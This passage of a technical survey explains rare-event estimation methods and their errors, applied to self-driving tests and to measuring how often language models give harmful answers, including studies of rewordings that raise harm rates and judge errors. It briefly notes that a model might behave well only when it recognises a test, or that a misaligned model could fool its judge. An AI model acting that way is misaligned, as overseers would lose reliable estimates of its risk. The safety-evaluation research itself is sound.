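Autoware also crashes too often to show how much importance sampling can help. At one crash every 330 miles, plain simulation would reach a 10 percent error after about 33,000 miles, but a car as safe as a human driver would need 33 million. For such a car, the method may fail to make some kinds of crash more frequent, because it decides which manoeuvres are dangerous by predicting crashes with a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. If the car fails in a situation that a human would handle easily, the method may not identify the situation as critical.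 The traffic then behaves normally, and such failures occur no more often than in plain simulation.

The long drives revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. At one roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck while replanning its path around a merging car, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

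### Upper bounds instead of estimates

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Mansur Arief and colleagues warn that a method may miss some failures and produce an underestimate that nobody can detect. They therefore estimate an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. They call a proposal certifiable if it comes with a mathematical guarantee of efficiency, and they obtain that guarantee for estimating the upper bound.

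The method trains a neural network to separate failures from safe runs, then adjusts it to classify more inputs as failures until every input it classifies as safe is less extreme than at least one run that was safe. This enlarged failure region contains all the true failures if failure is *monotone*, meaning that making an input more extreme never turns a failure into a success. Because the network is a known formula, unlike the black-box simulator, an optimiser can find all the most likely points of the enlarged region. The method then estimates the region's probability by importance sampling, using a mixture proposal centred on those points.

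Suppose the most extreme safe run in the running example is at 4.9. Under monotonicity, everything below 4.9 is safe, so the upper bound on the failure probability is $4.8 \times 10^{-7}$, about 1.7 times the true value. Safe runs closer to 5 would tighten this bound. In the two-sided example, the same assumption would make us classify −6 as safe because it is less than 4.9, and the "upper bound" would be below the true probability of $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$.

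Monotonicity is plausible for one car following another, where harder braking by the car in front makes a crash more likely. It is much less plausible in mixed traffic. Autoware's roundabout fault depended on a particular relative position, and faults like that can violate monotonicity.

### Use in industry

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers on testing self-driving systems to 21 practitioners at a long-established car company. Sixteen of the papers generate critical driving situations, but only one of these is described as estimating a failure probability. That paper's method learns a distribution of car-following situations from real traffic and applies subset simulation. The practitioners said that they already used similar techniques and that the key limitation was the large number of inputs needed to describe a driving situation.

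Subset simulation can handle 1,000 inputs, as Zuev's test showed, so the number of inputs is only part of the difficulty. Someone also has to specify how the inputs vary together. In discussing another paper, the practitioners noted that a statistical model of driving situations must capture complicated correlations between them. An error in those correlations changes the base distribution and therefore the probability that the method estimates.

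They also reported that many of the company's test situations are recordings of real drives, which its tools cannot yet freely alter. This is an obstacle because importance sampling and splitting both need a simulator that can generate new situations, and a fixed recording can only be replayed.

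## Can they estimate how often a language model does harm?

A language model can act as its own simulator. It writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a random draw decides which one comes next. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of a whole answer $x_1, \dots, x_T$ to a prompt $c$ as the product

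$$P(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Anyone with access to these probabilities can compute the base probability of any answer exactly, and so the likelihood ratio that importance sampling needs.

With the same prompt and settings, a language model's answer in a test comes from exactly the same distribution as its answer to a user. Unlike a traffic simulator, which only approximates traffic, the test runs the same program that serves users. Modeling error can still come from the judgment of which answers are harmful, usually made by another model, and from assumptions about which prompts users will send and how often.

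### Rare tokens from small models

The problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a random prompt makes a model output a particular token that it almost never chooses. Each prompt was a string of independently drawn tokens, such as English words or hexadecimal characters, and the model always output its most likely next token. For three small models and eight kinds of prompt, they found the true probabilities by running 4.3 billion random prompts. They picked target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and allowed each method the equivalent of about 65,000 runs.

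Two of their methods used importance sampling. One changed the probabilities of the prompt's tokens separately at each position, favouring tokens that pushed the model towards the target. The other used a Markov chain that could also account for combinations of tokens, and it did better on larger models, where combinations probably matter more.

*Activation extrapolation* estimates the probability of the target token without searching for prompts that produce it. It records the model's internal state just before the output for $n$ ordinary prompts and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives $n^2$ synthetic states, about 4.3 billion from 65,000 runs. The estimate is the fraction of these states that lead to the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

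Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains why ARC is still more interested in extrapolation. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate its probability as zero. Treating the hash as random gives $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of harm. With importance sampling, this means training on the failures it finds, which developers already do, whereas extrapolation might reduce failures that nobody can find.

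### Splitting inside the network

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied adaptive multilevel splitting to the same test problems. The Markov chains that splitting uses for fixed inputs work best with small steps, and there are no small steps between one word and another. Parulekar and Liu therefore varied the model's internal state, a list of 512 numbers, instead of the prompt. The score was the target token's margin over the best alternative.

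The chain accepts or rejects a move using the probability of each internal state, but nobody has a formula for that probability. Parulekar and Liu therefore fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the states that ordinary prompts produce. Even with perfect sampling, the method is then unbiased only for the fitted distribution, not for the language model. The main advantage of the setting is an exact simulator of internal states, and this method replaces it with an approximate one. They traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. The extreme states that the chain reaches may also not correspond to any real text. They recommend treating the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds.

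Which method looks best also depends on how one scores the errors. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, Wu and Hilton's loss was

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returned for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real user would not have.

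Parulekar and Liu scored estimates with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their splitting method did best on two of the three models and tied with activation extrapolation on the third. When the loss penalised underestimates heavily, activation extrapolation did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate.

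### Harmful answers from larger models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept each prompt fixed and let the answer vary. They asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions, without trying to bypass that training. The table shows the share of questions that received at least one harmful answer. The middle column shows the result for a single answer, generated by choosing the most likely token at every step.

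| Model | Single answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A question with a harm probability of one in 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, so the 74 percent figure does not mean that Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers 74 percent of the time. For questions that produced no harmful answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.03 percent on the harm probability.

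To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues drew answers from a less safe variant of the same model and weighted them by the likelihood ratio. A variant that is too different gives answers that the original would almost never write, so they used the cross-entropy objective to choose among many candidates, including some that mixed in the original model's predictions. With 1,000 weighted answers per question, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 unweighted answers from the original model. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, and saved more samples for flattery, which was rarer.

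Harm is harder to estimate for long answers because the likelihood ratio has one factor per token. Suppose the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's harmful answers and the variant averages 0.05 per token. Over 200 tokens it adds up to 10, and Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula gives a required sample size of about 22,000. Over 400 tokens it adds up to 20, and the required size is about 485 million. One of Angell and colleagues' remedies is to return to the original model partway through the answer, after which every factor is exactly 1. Feng and colleagues limited their traffic weights in the same way.

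Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the proposal to produce the event often while keeping the weights stable. Their events include particular tokens appearing in a text. For such events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training is counted. The estimates are still rough. When each estimate used 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, 95 percent of the estimates for events rarer than $10^{-7}$ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

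### Splitting partly written answers

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a form of splitting that draws every token from the original model. The method comes from molecular simulation and works as follows:

1. Start $N$ empty answers, each with weight $1/N$.
2. Extend every answer by a fixed number of tokens.
3. Sort the partial answers into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending in harm.
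4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the group's members in proportion to their weights, so that some members get several copies and others disappear. Divide the group's total weight equally among the places.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are nearly complete, then finish them without regrouping. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers.

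Suppose that 2 of 100 partial answers look dangerous, and that a tenth of such answers end in harm. Plain sampling would produce 0.2 harmful answers on average and would usually find none. If we instead continue 50 copies of the dangerous partial answers, each copy has weight $0.02/50 = 0.0004$, and about five end in harm. The estimate is then about 0.002, which is correct. But all 50 copies come from two partial answers, so the 2 percent share remains uncertain.

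The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, even a random one, because step 4 preserves each group's total weight without favouring any of its members. The grouping affects only the variance. Ideally, it would be based on the probability that a partial answer will end in harm, which is the committor from the earlier section on splitting. As Yang and colleagues point out, computing this probability exactly means summing over every continuation, and GPT-2 Small has about $10^{47}$ possible continuations of ten tokens.

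Liu and colleagues tried several substitutes on a model that writes children's stories. The event was that another model rated the story as toxic, which had a probability of about $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ for one prompt. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. These relative errors follow from the spread they report over about 40 repetitions, and the figure for plain sampling from the usual formula:

| Method | Relative error of one estimate | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
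|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 237% | 1 |
| Groups based on internal states, later on the judge's score | 161% | 2.2 |
| Groups based on the judge's score throughout | 386% | 0.38 |
| Random groups | 565% | 0.18 |
| Importance sampling as in Angell and colleagues | 300% | 0.62 |

The judge's score works poorly early on because the first few words of a story rarely reveal that it will turn toxic. The model's internal state predicts toxicity better at that stage. But the best grouping in the table only about doubled the efficiency of plain sampling, and the error in a typical estimate was larger than the probability itself. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the average over all repetitions was within 4 percent of the reference value. That agreement is partly luck, because the average was uncertain by about 25 percent and the reference value, which was based on about 13 toxic stories, by about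 28 percent.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with harmful questions, weighted ensemble estimates were closer to the reference values than importance sampling estimates. But most of the events shown were not rare. For a question about disinformation, 2.6 percent of the answers were harmful, and plain sampling with the same 1,024 answers would have had a relative error of 19 percent, about the same as the weighted ensemble's. The gain was clearer for a question about illegal goods, where the probability of harm was 0.25 percent and the weighted ensemble's error was about 27 percent, compared with 62 percent for plain sampling.

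### Extrapolation

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small test to those in a much larger deployment. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude 3 and 3.5 models. For each test prompt they computed an *elicitation probability* $p$, the probability that a random answer shows the behaviour, and converted it to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

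$$\ln P(\psi > s) \approx a s + b.$$

*Extreme value theory*, the study of the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions.

Suppose the elicitation probability $p$ exceeds $10^{-6}$ for one prompt in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for one in 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. On the line, it falls by the same factor for every further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore about 0.2 percent for the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7 percent for the most dangerous of 100,000.

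Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the settings they tried, 72 percent of forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were that close. These forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

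Researchers can also extrapolate from blends of two models. They combine the predictions of the model under test with those of a less safe variant, in different proportions, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. Once the compliance rate is below half, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as the tested model's share rises. If the rate is 10 percent at a share of 0.6, 1 percent at 0.7 and 0.1 percent at 0.8, extending the line gives a rate of one in 100,000 for the tested model alone.

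On Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, this method needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts than plain sampling to classify requests by whether the model complied with them at least once in 100,000 rollouts. A method can classify requests well even if its probability estimates are all too high or too low.

More fundamentally, the two models may fail in different ways. Suppose the tested model produces one kind of insult once in 100,000 answers and another kind once in a million, while the less safe variant produces only the rarer kind. The line would then predict one in a million, which is 11 times too low. Importance sampling with the same variant would probably make the same mistake at first, but more samples would eventually correct it if the variant gave the missing insults any probability. With extrapolation, more rollouts would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong line.

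### Which estimates have been checked?

The rarest probabilities with a reliable reference value are for small models or simple events. Probabilities of harm have reference values only where harm is fairly common:

| Study | Models | Event | Rarest probability checked, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | 1 to 4 layers | A particular next token | $10^{-9}$ |
| Yang and colleagues | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | Particular tokens, combinations or text scores | $10^{-9}$ |
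| Liu and colleagues | 33 million parameters | A toxic story | $10^{-5}$ |
| Angell and colleagues | 1 to 14 billion parameters | A harmful answer | $10^{-4}$ |

Even the last figure is too favorable. At a probability of $10^{-4}$, the 10,000 plain answers behind each reference value include one harmful answer on average, so that value has a relative error of 100 percent. Angell and colleagues left out questions for which they found no harmful answers, so their comparison hardly tests the method on rarer harms.

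### Errors by the judge

More samples bring an estimate closer to the probability that the judge calls an answer harmful. Suppose the judge catches a share $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $r$ of the harmless ones. The estimate then converges to

$$sp + r(1-p).$$

If the true probability of a harmful answer is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate will be about 100 times too high. With 10,000 answers sampled per question, the judge would also flag at least one answer for 63 percent of questions, even if every answer were harmless.

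False alarms could therefore explain part of the rise to 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, but probably not most of it. The same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9 percent of questions with Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were equally common for every question and both models, they would occur in at most about two in 100,000 answers. This argument is rough because a refusal is easier to judge than a half-hearted answer.

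A judge can also miss harm, which Angell and colleagues warn could happen with a sufficiently capable misaligned model. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided using a judge by computing the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute and gives an exact probability, but it leaves out the same instructions in a different word order.

The definition of harm may also change. In another story test by Liu and colleagues, lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 raised the reference probability from $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. With the best grouping, weighted ensemble samples collected for the old threshold still estimated the new probability to within about 1 percent. Importance sampling with a proposal aimed at the old threshold underestimated it by 58 percent, because it had rarely produced the stories that counted as failures only under the new threshold.

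### Errors in the assumed prompts

Small changes in wording can matter far more than sampling error. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. These are the estimated probabilities of a harmful answer for two of the questions:

| Topic | Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.15% |
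| | Llama-3.1-8B | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 45% |

The lowest figures may be too low, because the proposal could have missed some kinds of harmful answer. The high figures are easier to trust, because plain sampling of the most harmful rewordings quickly produced harmful answers.

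If users chose all 26 wordings of the xenophobia question equally often, Llama-3.1-8B's average harm probability would be at least $0.28/26$, or about 1 percent. That is over 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording, so we can learn little about a whole topic from a precise estimate for one prompt.

Researchers can use estimates for many prompts to predict the risk on new ones. If a share $F$ of the test prompts has a harm probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds it is $1 - F^n$. Angell and colleagues tested this by using 30 percent of their reworded questions to predict the other 70 percent, and the predictions were accurate. The test was easy because a random split puts rewordings of the same questions in both groups. Real users may ask about other things, and Jones and colleagues add that people who want to misuse a model can adapt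 their prompts to its answers.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply subset simulation to prompts. A fixed random mapping turns a few normal variables into a string of tokens, so Markov chains can move through prompts in small steps. The method needs only the model's answers, so it is one of the few that outsiders can use on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On those two models, they tested for excessively long output rather than harm. The estimates varied substantially with the mapping, and Eshra and colleagues say the estimates do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in actual use. They note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, whose prompts resemble real use, cannot measure sufficiently rare behaviour.

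Differences between test prompts and real ones can also let a model behave well only when it recognises a test. With identical prompts and settings, its answers would have the same distribution in tests as in use. Wu and Hilton suggest a test distribution wide enough to give some probability to every prompt that could occur in use. But the estimated probability of harm could then differ from the probability in use. If a prompt that always triggers harm makes up one in a million test prompts but one in a thousand real ones, the test understates the risk from that prompt by a factor of 1,000.

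The simulator is also inexact when other people or programs take part. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last answer, so Angell and colleagues propose adding a simulated user. An agent that runs code or uses outside services would need simulations of those too, and the estimated probability of harm would depend on how accurate the simulations are.

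## How much of the error comes from the simulator and not from the sampling?

Let $\hat p$ be an estimate, $p$ the failure probability that the simulator implies, and $p_{\text{true}}$ the failure probability in the real world. The total error is

$$\hat p - p_{\text{true}} = (\hat p - p) + (p - p_{\text{true}}).$$

The *sampling error* is the gap between $\hat p$ and $p$, and the *model error* is the gap between $p$ and $p_{\text{true}}$. More runs do not reduce the model error.

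Suppose the input in the running example has a standard deviation of 1.05, but the analyst assumes it is 1. The failure threshold is then 4.76 standard deviations above the mean instead of 5, and the true failure probability is $9.6 \times 10^{-7}$, about 3.3 times the value under the analyst's assumption. With 10,000 draws from the proposal centred at 5, the analyst will typically report $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$, with a 95 percent interval from $2.73 \times 10^{-7}$ to $3.00 \times 10^{-7}$. With a million draws, the interval narrows to between $2.85 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2.88 \times 10^{-7}$. Both intervals lie far below the true probability because they account only for sampling error, not for the error in the assumed standard deviation.

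Because the failure region is far out in the tail, an error of 1 percent in the standard deviation changes $p$ by nearly 30 percent. Reducing the model error to the sampling error of 2.4 percent would require knowing the standard deviation to within 0.09 percent, which takes about 590,000 real measurements. With 200 measurements, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is 5 percent.

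Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, measure this sensitivity by the relative change in $p$ per unit change in a parameter $\theta$. It equals an average over the failures alone:

$$\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ln f_\theta(X)}{\partial\theta}\;\Big|\;X\in A\right].$$

In the running example, the sensitivity to the standard deviation is the average of $x^2-1$ over inputs above 5, or 25.9. Anyone who has already sampled the failures can compute it without further runs. Dupuis and colleagues also derive an upper limit that holds for every event with at least a given probability, so computing it requires no rare-event simulation. Here the limit is 33.7, fairly close to the actual value. The Cramér–Rao bound, the standard inequality for such sensitivities, gives a limit of about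 2,600.

### Uncertain parameters

Engineers often divide uncertainty into *epistemic* and *aleatory*. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. For example, uncertainty about the speed of next year's strongest wind is aleatory. But Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, points out that engineers estimate the distribution of wind loads from past records, so that distribution is also uncertain.

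*Nested simulation* keeps the two apart. An outer loop draws parameter values from a distribution that expresses what the analyst knows about them. For each draw, an inner loop estimates the failure probability with those values fixed. If the inner estimates are unbiased, the law of total variance splits their spread into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat p\mid\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(p(\theta)\big).$$

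The term with the average variance is the sampling error, and the other is the effect of not knowing the parameters.

Suppose the analyst's uncertainty about the standard deviation is described by a normal distribution centred at 1 with a spread of 0.05, roughly what 200 measurements would give. The failure probability then has a 95 percent range from $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$. With 10,000 draws in each inner loop, sampling accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the total variance. Even 100 draws would be enough here, because their sampling error of 24 percent is small compared with that range.

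The average over the outer loop is $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$, almost twice the value for a standard deviation of exactly 1, because raising the standard deviation by 5 percent increases $p$ far more than lowering it by 5 percent reduces it. Drawing new parameters for every run in a single loop takes less computation than nested simulation. *Evaluation of failure probability under parameter epistemic uncertainty* compares the two methods for aerospace systems. In the running example, the single loop would give the same average but not the range.

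### Reusing one set of rare samples

If the parameters affect only the probabilities of the inputs, nested simulation can reweight one set of simulator runs for every parameter draw instead of repeating the rare-event calculation. In the running example, the analyst keeps the 10,000 draws centred at 5 and replaces the base density in the likelihood ratio with a normal density of standard deviation 1.05. The reweighted draws give an estimate of $9.6 \times 10^{-7}$ with a relative error of 2.3 percent.

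Moracchini, Pigeon and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to whole trajectories of molecules in *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics*. Their simulators are neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. In the event they study, a butane molecule starts at the edge of its most stable shape and twists into another shape before falling back. They use adaptive multilevel splitting to generate trajectories in which this happens, then compute a likelihood ratio for each trajectory that compares its probability under new network parameters with its probability under the original ones.

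One splitting run took about an hour on a graphics processor, and preparing the weights took another half hour. Each further set of parameters then took almost no time, which made the method about 1,000 times faster than repeating the splitting run for every set. The method works only while the weights stay stable, so the parameters can't change much and the trajectories can't be too long.

Moracchini and colleagues tested two small networks against a larger one, which they treated as the truth. Model error was negligible compared with sampling noise for the more accurate small network, but larger than the noise for the other. Reweighting gave the less accurate network a correspondingly wider range, which included the larger network's value.

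Moracchini and colleagues fine-tuned the two small networks on data from the stable shapes, where a molecule spends most of its time. Both networks predicted how often the molecule left its most stable shape to within 3 percent of the reference, but discrepancies in the rare-event probability were around 50 percent. A simulator can therefore be accurate for common behaviour and much less accurate for the rare event.

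The result also depends on the distribution of parameters in the outer loop. Ordinary Bayesian regression would have made this distribution misleadingly narrow. Because the training data contain almost no noise, with enough data the distribution concentrates tightly around the best-fitting parameters, even if no parameters fit well. Moracchini and colleagues instead used a method that widens the distribution to reflect the remaining misfit.

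### Too little data about the tail

So far, we have assumed that the shape of the input distribution is known and only its parameters are uncertain. In *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) ask what happens if an analyst draws inputs from the empirical distribution of the observed data, so that no simulated input can exceed the largest observed one. They study the probability that the sum of $n$ independent inputs exceeds a high threshold.

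The simulator's share of the error depends on how the sum gets large. With *light-tailed* inputs, such as normal or exponential ones, a large sum usually comes from every input being a little above average. In the 100-input version of the running example, where failure means a sum above 50, the inputs need to average only 0.5. Cutting each one off at its 99.9th percentile lowers the failure probability by about a third. With *heavy-tailed* inputs, whose tails fall only like a power of the value, one enormous input usually causes the failure. When Huang and colleagues cut off two heavy-tailed distributions at the same percentile, a failure probability of about $10^{-5}$ almost disappeared.

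The theorems apply as the number of inputs, $n$, goes to infinity and the threshold grows in proportion to $n$. For heavy tails, the estimate misses almost all of the probability if the cut-off is somewhat smaller than the gap between the threshold and the mean of the sum. It becomes reliable once the cut-off grows faster than that gap. For light tails, a cut-off that grows like the logarithm of $n$ is typically enough.

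Heavy-tailed inputs therefore require far more data than light-tailed ones. For a sum of $n$ heavy-tailed inputs and a probability $p$, the analyst needs more than about $n/p$ observations, which is a billion for 100 inputs and a probability of $10^{-7}$. The corresponding formula for exponential inputs gives about 1,400. Huang and colleagues caution that the derivation of these figures is not fully rigorous, but their experiments show the same pattern. With ten inputs and a probability of about $10^{-5}$, 1,000 observations gave usable estimates for light tails, while heavy tails needed about a million for similar results.

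They then tested the *bootstrap*, a standard way to measure uncertainty from limited data. It draws many new data sets from the original one, with replacement, and repeats the estimate on each. For normal inputs and a probability near $10^{-5}$, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true probability more than 90 percent of the time, even with only 100 observations. Those intervals were about 10,000 times as wide as the probability, which showed that the estimate was useless. For a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution, the intervals missed the true probability far too often with fewer than 10 million observations. A bootstrap sample can't contain a value larger than any in the original data, so it doesn't reflect the larger values that the data lack.

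Fitting a Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to the largest observations helped, but the result depended on how many the fit used. With a million observations and the top 0.5 percent, two of the three fitting methods gave intervals that contained the true value in 97 percent of 30 trials. With the top 5 percent, the intervals from those two methods never contained it. The fitted tail had slightly the wrong shape, and more data narrowed the interval without correcting this error.

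Huang and colleagues recommend first testing whether the data look heavy-tailed, which took about 10,000 observations in their experiments. If the data do look heavy-tailed, the analyst should collect well over $n/p$ observations or treat the estimate as probably too low. Such tests detect a heavy tail better than they measure how heavy it is.

### Errors in the simulator's structure

A simulator can also be wrong in ways that no choice of parameters would fix. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001 to add a *discrepancy term*, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) describes:

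$$y(x) = m(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is a real measurement, $m$ the simulator's prediction, $\delta$ the simulator's systematic error at input $x$, and $\varepsilon$ the measurement noise. A *Gaussian process*, a distribution over smooth curves, represents what the analyst believes about $\delta$ before seeing data, and measurements then narrow that distribution.

We often can't tell from the data whether a parameter is wrong or the simulator has a discrepancy, because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Tuo and Wu (2017) report in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* that the method can give unreasonable parameter values, but that its predictions of measurements are more dependable.

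The bigger difficulty with rare failures is that they occur far from the data. *Model Discrepancy*, a set of lecture slides, warns that Gaussian processes extrapolate poorly. Suppose tests of a real system cover inputs from −3 to 3 and show no discrepancy from the running example's simulator. At 5, the Gaussian process's estimate of the discrepancy mostly reflects what the analyst assumed before the tests. If the real score there is 0.25 higher than the simulated one, which the tests would not show, failures begin at an input of 4.75 and their probability is 3.5 times as high.

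Numerical error is easier to control. Many engineering simulators solve their equations on a grid. *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (Wagner, Latz and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for convex failure regions, the resulting error in $p$ is at most roughly proportional to the grid's error times the first-order (FORM) estimate. A finer grid therefore reduces it. If a surrogate replaces the simulator, the analyst can also aim for an estimate that errs high. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reviews this approach.

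Another check is to compare rival models. Replacing a normal load with a Gumbel load in Köhler's structural example raised the failure probability 27-fold. Different estimation methods can disagree far more. In *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (2018), an existing extrapolation method gave $1.7 \times 10^{-41}$ and the paper's own method gave $1.7 \times 10^{-21}$ for the same case. The paper could not explain the difference and preferred the higher figure because it was more cautious. That choice is sensible, but even the higher figure could still be too low. Agreement between rival models wouldn't rule out error either, because they may share a wrong assumption.

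### The worst case nearby

Instead of listing rival models, an analyst can consider every distribution within some distance of the base distribution and find the one with the highest failure probability. Let the distance be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the alternative from the base distribution, and let $\eta$ be the largest value allowed. The worst alternative multiplies the probability of every failure by one factor and that of everything else by another, because any other change would use up divergence without producing more failures. Its failure probability $q$ therefore solves

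$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \eta.$$

For the running example with $\eta = 0.001$, the solution is $q = 1.8 \times 10^{-4}$, about 640 times $p$.

This alternative is almost the same as the base distribution, except that about one draw in 5,500 is a failure. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one of these failures, an analyst would need about 16,000 real observations. The result also depends very little on how safe the system looks in the simulator:

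| Simulator's failure probability | Worst case for $\eta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|
| $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | $9.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $10^{-12}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |

In the running example, $\eta$ must be at most $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ to guarantee that the true probability is no more than double the simulator's. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives a general inequality with the same dependence, $q \le p\,e^{1+\eta/p}$, which is informative only if $\eta$ is not much larger than $p$.

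A factor of 640 may be far too pessimistic, because few physical processes would add failures and change nothing else. If only the standard deviation can change, the same divergence allows it to rise by 3.2 percent, which makes failure 2.2 times as likely. Ruling out that error takes about 1,900 observations.

Other measures of distance give less extreme bounds. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) introduced bounds based on the Rényi divergence, which penalises large density ratios more heavily. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) finds that these bounds are usually tighter for sufficiently rare events. With a Rényi divergence of order 2, scaled to match the Kullback–Leibler divergence for small changes, a limit of 0.001 allows the running example's probability to rise to $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$, or 85 times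 $p$.

The tighter bound relies on a stronger assumption about the tail. The Rényi divergence of a Student's t-distribution from a normal one is infinite for every order above 1, so this bound excludes the heavy tails that Huang and colleagues warn about. Their results suggest that a moderate amount of data is often not enough to justify excluding them.

### A floor under very small probabilities

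Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general argument. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $S$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X\mid S)\,P(S) + P(X\mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S).$$

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed. If the probability of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a thousand, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible flaw, and a more precise calculation within the same model would not reduce that part.

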